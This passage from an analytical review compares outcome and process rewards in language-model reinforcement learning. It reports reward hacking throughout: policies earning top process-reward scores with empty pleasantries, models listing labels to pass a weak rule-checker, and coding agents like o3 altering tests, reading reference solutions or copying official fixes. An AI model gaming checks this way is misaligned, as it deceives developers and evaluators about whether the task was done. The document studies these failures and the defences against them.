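| Computed by a learned model | Helpfulness of the summary: used for 400 steps, with signs of hacking | Process reward model: tried and abandoned. Harmlessness of the whole response: used for 400 steps |

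DeepSeek used rules for both results and reasoning, and it was wary of learned models for both. The one example of reward hacking that it illustrates with a graph involved a learned outcome reward, given once, at the end of each response. That reward was as sparse as the accuracy reward, but the model still hacked it. The example therefore supports trusting rules over learned judges more directly than it supports sparse rewards over dense ones.

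To separate the two choices, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could compare a learned model that scores final answers with one that scores steps, using the same questions and similar training data. Or they could compare a rule that checks each step with one that checks only the result, in a field such as formal logic, where both exist. DeepSeek reports neither comparison.

Process rewards are still harder to use in practice because steps are difficult to define and judge. Maths questions often have a known answer that a program can check, but nobody has a comparable rule for the steps of an ordinary written solution, so a developer who insists on rules will mostly end up rewarding outcomes. This is a good reason for DeepSeek's choice, but it depends on what rules can currently check. It does not show that a correct reward for steps would specify the task less faithfully.

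DeepSeek reports that a language model can also serve as a robust judge when it compares a short answer with a known correct one. It found that this worked less well for long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. The reference answer may therefore protect the reward as much as the use of a fixed program does, because it leaves the judge little room for error.

DeepSeek had already stated its preference for rules in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used them wherever possible because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but it offered no experiment to support this claim. For questions that rules could not handle, it used a learned reward model, which it trained on examples that included the reasoning behind each score to make the model harder to hack.

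How hard a rule is to exploit depends on the task. If the answer is a particular number, the model can pass only by producing that number, though its reasoning may still be wrong. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward 12.5 to 25 percent of the time. On coding tasks, a program can game the tests and pass without solving the problem.

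For more than 7,000 contest problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek discarded the cases that known correct solutions failed, then selected cases that known incorrect solutions failed. This makes an incorrect solution less likely to pass, but only if its errors are similar to those in the incorrect solutions DeepSeek had collected.

DeepSeek also chose training questions that rules could check, leaving mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. R1's success therefore shows how well rule-based outcome rewards work on tasks that rules can check, but it is little evidence of how well they work on other tasks. DeepSeek used a learned verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model that writes proofs.

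## How learned process rewards are exploited, and what repairs them

DeepSeek abandoned its process reward model without publishing measurements. Other researchers have since trained language models on such rewards and reported the results. In some runs, the policy earned high scores with answers as empty as "Thank you." In others, a similar reward model sped up training or improved accuracy because the researchers also checked the final answer.

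### From step labels to a reward

Developers usually build a process reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a score, then training the model on solutions in which every step has a label. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used labels from the PRM800K dataset, for which people judged whether each step of a maths solution was correct. Other developers avoid human labelling by estimating each step's chance of success. A language model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75.

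Some step labels measure whether a step is correct, and others measure how likely it is to lead to success. A wrong step can still be likely to lead to success if the model usually notices the mistake later, and a correct step can be unlikely to if it doesn't help solve the problem.

Early results for process rewards were encouraging. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, summarise a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues on maths word problems. Training on outcomes alone needed few labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on steps substantially reduced reasoning errors. A year later, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of the training solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8 percent over a reward model trained on final answers.

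Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished answers, and process reward models still do this well. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 1,024 answers to each MATH question. The answer with the best step scores was right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer and 42.4 percent for a single answer.

Training on a reward model's scores is harder than using them to choose among finished answers. Choosing leaves the answers unchanged, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything the reward model was trained to score. The scores are also far from perfect to begin with. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, Cheng and colleagues' model scored 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the previous best.

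### High scores for wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two open families of process reward model. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success at each step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step. They ran three tests, each putting more pressure on the scores than the one before.

They began by editing existing solutions and recording how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Rephrasing, padding, shortening or reordering a solution should barely change its score, and the average changed by at most 0.04. But the models often missed edits that made the reasoning wrong. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, the average score fell by 0.85 under Qwen and 0.45 under Skywork. When a solution contained an invented assumption, it fell by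 0.78 under Qwen and only 0.15 under Skywork.

"Reward Under Attack" leaves unclear whether Skywork or Qwen is better at detecting a solution that belongs to a different question. The main text says that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the appendix reports a larger average drop in reward for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

The next test was an automated search for text that raises a flawed solution's score when added to it. With the smallest Skywork model, the text it found raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 and worked almost as well on eight solutions to other problems. The search was much less effective against the larger Skywork model and failed against Qwen.

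Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent. In the detailed results, the reward from the small Skywork reward model rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent, about one of the exam's 30 problems. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

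The two policies exploited their reward models differently. The one trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To see how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

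The policy trained on Qwen's scores ended up giving the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that checks for mistakes gives it the maximum score. The policy could leave out the solution, but the earlier search could only add text to a flawed one, whose worst step still determined the score. This is probably why the search failed against Qwen.

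### The missing comparison

Tiwari and colleagues report no run with a rule-based reward, so their experiment doesn't show whether the policy would have become more accurate if they had rewarded correct answers instead. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three rule-based methods on easier problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. It scored between 0 and 3.3 percent on AIME 2024, so accuracy below 4 percent is normal for this policy. The evidence of reward hacking is that the reward rose so far without a matching rise in accuracy, which can't happen when the reward is 1 for a right answer.

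Agrawal and colleagues also ran something close to the missing comparison. They used the same Qwen reward model, but multiplied the step scores to get one reward per answer. The small policy reached 31.2 percent accuracy on GSM8K when trained with this reward and 71.1 percent with a rule-based one. On MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, the figures were 14.2 and 39.8 percent. These problems were not too hard for the policy, so the process reward model made training worse.

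With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K (92.0 and 92.3 percent). The larger policy may be less prone to this failure, but Agrawal and colleagues also trained it differently. They updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could drift.

### Adding scores up or taking the lowest

A learned process reward can fail because the reward model misjudges steps, because the formula that combines its scores favours bad answers, or because frequent rewards are harmful in themselves. Frequent rewards can't explain Tiwari and colleagues' results, because each answer received a single number, as it would under an outcome reward. That number was either Skywork's score for the last step or Qwen's lowest score for any step.

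The choice of formula for combining step scores can reverse the order of two answers even if every score is reasonable. Suppose one answer has ten mediocre steps scoring 0.6 each, another has four good steps scoring 0.95 each, and a third is one harmless sentence scoring 0.99.

| Reward for the answer | Ten steps at 0.6 | Four steps at 0.95 | One empty sentence at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0.99 |
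| Product | 0.006 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Adding up positive step scores rewards length, for the same reason the corridor's bonus rewarded pacing back and forth. Taking the minimum or the product instead ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but an extra step can never raise either, so both favour answers with as few steps as possible.

Cheng and colleagues compared training on the sum of step rewards with training on their minimum. In one example from their runs, the first three steps were general thinking and scored well, but several of the six solution steps that followed were wrong. Training on the sum made the opening steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to think about the problem without solving it.

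An alternative is to assign credit according to the worst step, since a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, and later steps receive nothing. Developers often use the same rule to choose among finished answers.

With the sum, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version did about as well as a policy trained only on checks of the final answer, and training reached that accuracy in roughly 30 percent of the steps. Cheng and colleagues give its average as 49.3 percent, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for the policy trained on answer checks.

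The minimum only delayed the hacking. At step 270 the reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers dropped, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used the process reward model alone. The policy had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a pleasantry cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. Reporting the best saved version makes this method look better than it is, since a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

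Checking the final answer for about a tenth of the training problems prevented this collapse. Across three base models, the mixed reward raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.0 points compared with checking the answers to all the problems. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came mostly from one test, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5 percent compared with 60.0. The average gain on the other four tests was about 0.6 points.

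### Rewarding progress

An empty sentence contains no errors but brings the solution no closer to the answer, so *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. This chance is measured with a separate policy, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from the points just before and just after the step.

Suppose the prover has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem when it starts from scratch. The table gives its chance after each step of two invented answers. After the last step, the chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

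| | Chance after steps 1 to 4 | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Right answer | 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Adding up the chances of success at each step favours the wrong answer, because it looked promising for longer. If each step is instead rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success, the intermediate chances cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total is the final result minus the starting chance of 0.4. The right answer therefore scores exactly 1 more than the wrong one, as it would under a plain success reward. Repeating a correct step or adding a pleasantry adds no reward unless it changes the chance of success.

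*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this result. A policy's advantage function is the change in expected return that an action brings about under that policy. If the advantage function of any fixed policy is used as the step reward, a policy that is optimal for that reward is also optimal for the original reward. The paper also proves that using the expected return itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy.

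The guarantee weakens as the estimates of these changes become less accurate. If a reward model supplies all the estimates, including the one after the last step, the total is its last estimate minus its first. Tiwari and colleagues used nearly this reward with Skywork, and the policy learned to inflate it. The total matches the real outcome only if a check of the answer replaces the last estimate. *Rewarding Progress* reports that reward models trained to predict progress made reinforcement learning and search more efficient.

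### Letting the final answer decide

Another repair leaves the step scores unchanged but restricts their effect on training. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents a version called PROGRS. It starts with the usual GRPO advantage from checking the final answer and adds a bonus based on the process reward model's scores. For wrong answers, it first subtracts the average score of all wrong answers to the same question, so that the bonuses for wrong answers average zero.

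In one of the paper's examples, a wrong but well-organised solution scores 0.736, while wrong answers to that question average 0.643, so its centred bonus is the difference, 0.093. If it is one of 16 answers, four of them right, its advantage before any bonus is −0.58. Adding the full score, with a weight of 1, would raise the advantage to 0.16, and training would make the wrong answer more likely. Adding the centred bonus instead raises it to −0.48, so training still makes the answer less likely, though slightly less so than a poorly reasoned wrong answer.

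Centring seems to change the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise. A positive bonus for every wrong answer pushes the policy towards wrong answers on average, and centring removes that push. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy and eight answers per question, accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.4 percent with outcome rewards alone, 74.9 percent with PROGRS and 67.8 percent with PROGRS without centring.

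Four other ways of using the process scores, tested with four answers per question, scored between 60.9 and 65.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 74.1 percent for PROGRS. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did better than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5 percent against 77.3) but worse on AMC 2023 (57.0 percent against 66.0). These comparisons exclude the extra computation needed to score the steps.

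Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model even more sparingly. Their method, VeriGate, trains on the final answer whenever some answers to a question are right and others wrong. It uses step scores only when every answer is wrong and GRPO therefore learns nothing from the outcome. This was common before training, when the small policy got no reward on 45.6 percent of the MATH problems.

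Much of the repair comes from this restriction, which Agrawal and colleagues call a gate. Adding it to the reward that multiplies step scores raised the small policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2 to 71.0 percent, almost exactly the outcome-only figure. The full method, which also gives each step its own credit, reached 72.1 percent.

VeriGate's gains over outcome-only training are modest. Averaged over all six tests, accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8 percent for the small policy and from 42.0 to 43.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter policy. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 percent for the small policy, but this is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from one test, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent.

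The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent. The papers used different training data and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Policy | Final answer only | Process reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Cheng and colleagues) | 79.4 | 81.8 (minimum) | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (Agrawal and colleagues) | 39.8 | 14.2 (product) | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Agrawal and colleagues) | 61.7 | 61.0 (product) | 62.3 |
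| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Rezaei Ravari and colleagues) | 68.4 | not tested | 74.9 |

VeriGate only partly fixes the flaw in summing step scores. When every answer to a question is wrong, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all these totals by the same amount doesn't affect training. But a reward model that overrates every step raises the totals more in long answers than in short ones, so training can still favor padding on the hardest questions.

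*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) keeps padding from earning extra reward by merging consecutive correct steps into one unit, called a thought, and rewarding it once. In correct answers, the reward is proportional to the share of answers to that question that are correct. Process feedback is therefore strongest on questions the policy can already solve, and when every answer is wrong the method reduces to outcome-only training. VeriGate makes the opposite choice. He and colleagues report that their method beat outcome-only training with fewer problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.3 points on AIME 2024 after training on 700 problems.

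These two methods rest on opposite assumptions about whether step scores are useful when a policy never succeeds. Agrawal and colleagues found some evidence that they are. They selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every sampled answer was still wrong after a first round of training, and trained the small policy on those alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0 percent with outcome rewards and 36.4 percent with the process reward model, even though the latter used the product formula that had done so badly on the full set.

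### Whether step labels are needed

If the final answer has to constrain the step scores, the step labels may not add much information of their own. Jia and colleagues compared two ways of learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, one with the true reward for every step and one with only the total for each attempt. They prove that a learner can recover good enough step rewards from the totals by fitting a reward function whose sums match them. Learning from totals needs more data, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their bound allows cubic growth, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many attempts.

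The result depends on how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy will do. Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the new policy always chooses yes. The new policy makes each individual choice twice as often as the recorded attempts do, but it produces the full sequence 1,024 times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual choices well is enough for learning from totals, although researchers had assumed that such learning depends on how well the attempts cover whole sequences.

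This helps less with language models. When a model writes one token at a time, its state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole sequence and the two numbers are essentially the same. In theory, totals are still not much worse than step labels, but the guarantee for either may require an impractical amount of data. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the reason is probably the learning algorithm. GRPO is a plausible example because, with outcome rewards, it gives every step of an answer the same credit.

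Palandye and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards without a learned reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list the intermediate calculations. A rule computed the process reward as the share of the model's steps that matched the reference, with a penalty for answers much longer than the reference solution. The process reward is also one number per answer, so the two rewards differ in what they measure, not in how often the model receives them.

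The process reward led to 63.7 percent accuracy and the outcome reward to 53.8 percent. A mixture with 90 percent of the weight on the process reward led to 61.1 percent, an even mixture to 57.4 percent, and a mixture with 10 percent on the process reward to 49.3 percent. Palandye and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that the two rewards conflict. But they ran each condition only once and warn that the differences are not statistically confirmed, so the low figure could also be due to chance.

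According to the paper's summary, the process reward made the reasoning more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's measurements contradict this. GPT-4o labelled the errors in solutions to a sample of 45 questions. Only 22 percent of the process-reward model's solutions counted as logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for the outcome-reward model. The process-reward model's solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-reward model. The process reward produced more right answers, but it rewarded matching calculations rather than coherent arguments.

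## Passing the test without doing the task

Process rewards worked best when a check of the final answer limited their effect. For programming tasks, that check is usually a test suite, which tries only some inputs. A developer can only reward passing a check, and a model can pass many checks without doing the task. This weakens the argument for rewarding only success, which assumes that such a reward leaves no gap to exploit.

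### Tampering and empty passes

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines a false positive as an output that the verifier accepts but that does not do the task. Ray wrote small verifiers with common programming mistakes and generated outputs designed to fool them. One verifier for arithmetic questions took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely reduced it to zero.

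A model can tamper with the check, for example by changing the tests or the program that computes the score. It can also leave the check alone and produce work that passes without doing the task, like a student who memorises the answers to the exam questions. Wang and colleagues put the two in separate classes in their survey because the second relies only on the check giving good and bad work the same score. Better security can prevent tampering but not the second kind of pass, since the check is working as its designer wrote it.

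### A rule about trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of models passing a test without doing the task. Each task describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a short general rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which repeats the labels and is useless for any other train.

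The usual check accepts both a rule and a list of the labels, because it tests only whether the answer gives the right label for each train in the task. It doesn't compare the answer with one reference rule because people can write the same rule in many equivalent ways, and the comparison would reject good answers.

Helff and colleagues expose the lists by renaming the trains. They recheck the model's answer on the same trains with new names, such as t1 for train 0, but with the same colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The method needs only the final answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning outsiders can't see.

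They tried this on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (their detailed results add up to 83). The table covers the 250 hardest tasks. Its last column is the score under the usual check, which counts both genuine rules and shortcuts.

| Model | Genuine rules (%) | Shortcuts (number) | Score under the usual check (%) |
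|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 184 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On these tasks, the usual check would rank GPT-5-nano first and GPT-5 third, although GPT-5 found a genuine rule about 17 times as often as GPT-5-nano. The check's ranking is therefore badly unfaithful to the task.

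Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra reasoning to find shortcuts, but it also helped GPT-5-mini find more genuine rules. Across all 1,000 tasks, the number rose from about 550 at low effort to about 795 at high effort, a much larger increase than in shortcuts. The model also became more likely to take a shortcut when it couldn't do the task.

Models without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, took no shortcuts. Lack of skill can't easily explain this, because listing the labels is much easier than finding the rule. GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard tasks but could have passed the usual check on many of them by listing the labels.

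Some of the shortcuts looked like rules. GPT-5 once answered, in effect, that a train goes east if it has any of the cars on a list it gave. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training encourages models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, and this was the easiest way to phrase a list as one.

### What the training contributed

The comparison between models has several weaknesses. It covers only one kind of puzzle, and the model families differ in size, data and other ways besides RLVR. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, as two of the three Olmo models in the study had gone through it and took none. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had the same set-up as one of those two but more RLVR training, and took 13 shortcuts.

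Helff and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy received its reward from the usual check and the other from the check with renamed trains.

When the usual check was the reward, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the usual check kept rising while the other levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 points, with a maximum reward of 10. When the renamed check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues report only one run with each check, on a fairly small model.

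*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) addresses the objection that model families differ in too many ways by comparing four open models with later versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. It uses eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. The grader checks only for a summary in the right format, so the model games the task if it invents one for the empty file.

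The later version gamed the tasks 32 to 170 percent more often than the earlier one in all four pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did so at least 56 percent more often than DeepSeek-V3. Averaged across the pairs, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Some developers also used learned reward models or other methods between the two versions, so rule-based outcome rewards may not account for the whole increase.

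### Cheating by coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs programs, which gives it far more ways to interfere with a check than a model that only answers questions. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests advanced AI models, described many cases in which OpenAI's o3 and other models changed the tests or scoring programs, or found the answer that theirs would be compared with.

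o3 cheated much more often on some sets of tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies at least 30 percent of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the set-up was different.

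The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but o3 can often recognise that it is cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it maintained that its actions were what the user wanted.

On one task that METR tested, asking o3 not to cheat did not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could be due to chance.

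o3 earned no reward during these tests. METR infers that it had learned to cheat in training, where cheating sometimes paid, and then did the same in similar situations. METR did not observe that training, so the controlled runs by Helff and colleagues are better evidence of the cause.

Deciding whether a run counts as cheating is often hard. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty with tests that contradict the task description. A program that follows the description must fail, so a model can pass only by writing code specially for the tests.

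*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating, the same models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the opportunity it had to cheat.

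The models may sometimes cheat on impossible tasks because they have no acceptable alternative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used similar problems with one wrong test, and let the model decline to submit anything. This option substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

Roth and colleagues also built their own benchmark from 89 computer tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, and a program recorded whether the agent did. The table shows how often two of the models opened these files.

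| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The figures from runs without an instruction probably overstate deliberate cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the note they reproduce only describes the files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The general warning is the more realistic test, because a developer who knew the exact weakness could remove it.

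### One model, three measurements

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks and defines a task's length as the time it takes a person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

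| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out makes the estimate very uncertain because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR judged from other test results that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which fits the lowest figure best.

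An outcome reward based on the same automatic checks would have been given to these runs as successes. METR could exclude them because it checked for cheating separately, which a developer who rewards only the final score doesn't do.

### Tests that accept too much

Audits have found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, even if the tests in the examples above are unusually weak. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model writes a patch (a change to the project's code) and succeeds if the changed code passes the tests. Before the audits, 93 Python developers had reviewed the problems.

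Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 of the problems. At least one incorrect patch passed on 14 of them, or about 29 percent. The 49 problems came from only two of the 12 projects, so the rate may not hold for the other ten.

Rajan also found that 134 models and agents scored 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak problems than on the other 35, after allowing for how hard people had judged each problem to be. Rajan takes this as evidence that models benefit from the weak tests. However, all 134 faced the same 49 problems. If a few of the 14 were easier than people had judged, every model would score higher on the weak problems, and testing more models would not remove the error.

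Real submissions give more direct evidence. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and ran them on patches from its 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78 percent of the patches that had previously passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026) give an example of a small gap in a test. A project needed to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. Those patches may well have been honest mistakes, but a reward based on that test would still reinforce them, just as it would reinforce deliberate cheating.

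### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be stricter than the task requires. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Some required a particular implementation, and others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), OpenAI chose problems on which models performed inconsistently across repeated runs, and experienced engineers reviewed each one at least six times. Even if all the unaudited problems are sound, faulty tests affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

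Harder problems seem to be affected more often. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged tests that demanded more than the description in 13 percent of problems that take a person less than 15 minutes, 25 percent of those that take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58 percent of longer ones. A developer who trains on difficult problems because the model already solves the easy ones may therefore be using the least reliable tests.

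Rajan's and OpenAI's findings concern opposite faults in different samples, so their percentages should not be added together. A single test suite can have both faults, for example by requiring a function name that the description doesn't mention while also accepting a wrong result. Rejecting correct work doesn't let a model cheat, but it teaches the model to avoid good solutions. How much each kind of error matters depends on how training responds to it.

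### Whether a better check is enough

A defender of outcome rewards can accept all of this and reply that the task needs a better check, not rewards for steps. The second training run by Helff and colleagues supports this reply well. The check with renamed trains is still rule-based, uses only the model's final answer and gives one reward at the end. The reward was just as sparse as before, and the shortcuts disappeared without anyone scoring the reasoning.

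A model could still pass both checks with a longer kind of list, by describing each eastbound train by its colours and loads and joining the descriptions with "or". Renaming doesn't change those attributes. Helff and colleagues measured cheating by the difference between the two checks, so their measurement would miss such a list. Testing each answer on trains that the model hasn't seen, which is also an outcome check, would catch most of these lists.

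Better checks are harder to write for software, where a simple renaming can't separate good work from bad. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 weak problems. The known correct patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. One of those tests required a function to do the opposite of its purpose. A second language model, which Rajan used to review the tests, approved many of the faulty ones. Rajan repaired 9 of the 11 problems by running every new test on the correct patch first and generating a replacement if the patch failed.

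That safeguard can still leave tests that only the reference solution passes. Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 problems and had to revise or remove those tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers turned confirmed false positives into new tests and kept a test only if it accepted the reference patch and every other patch they had not labelled a false positive. This left 493 new tests for 143 problems.

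Outcome checks can't detect some kinds of cheating. If an agent looks up the official fix and copies it, the patch is correct, so even a perfect test suite should accept it. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports this problem from training coding agents at Alibaba. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. In an analysis of training runs, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 percent of attempts, and 72.3 percent of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all attempts. Attempts that interfered with the evaluation software passed only 41.5 percent of the time, which suggests that better security had made tampering less useful.

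The Qwen Team responded by monitoring the agents' actions, including the commands they ran and the pages they opened, and penalising suspicious behaviour during training. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
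| Passed without it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored agent is worse when measured by the outcome reward alone. It is better only if the developer counts how the agent got its result, so monitoring is a process reward and not just a stronger outcome check. Monitoring also succeeded where the learned step scores in earlier experiments often failed, perhaps because it penalised particular forbidden actions and left the quality of the work to be measured by the tests.

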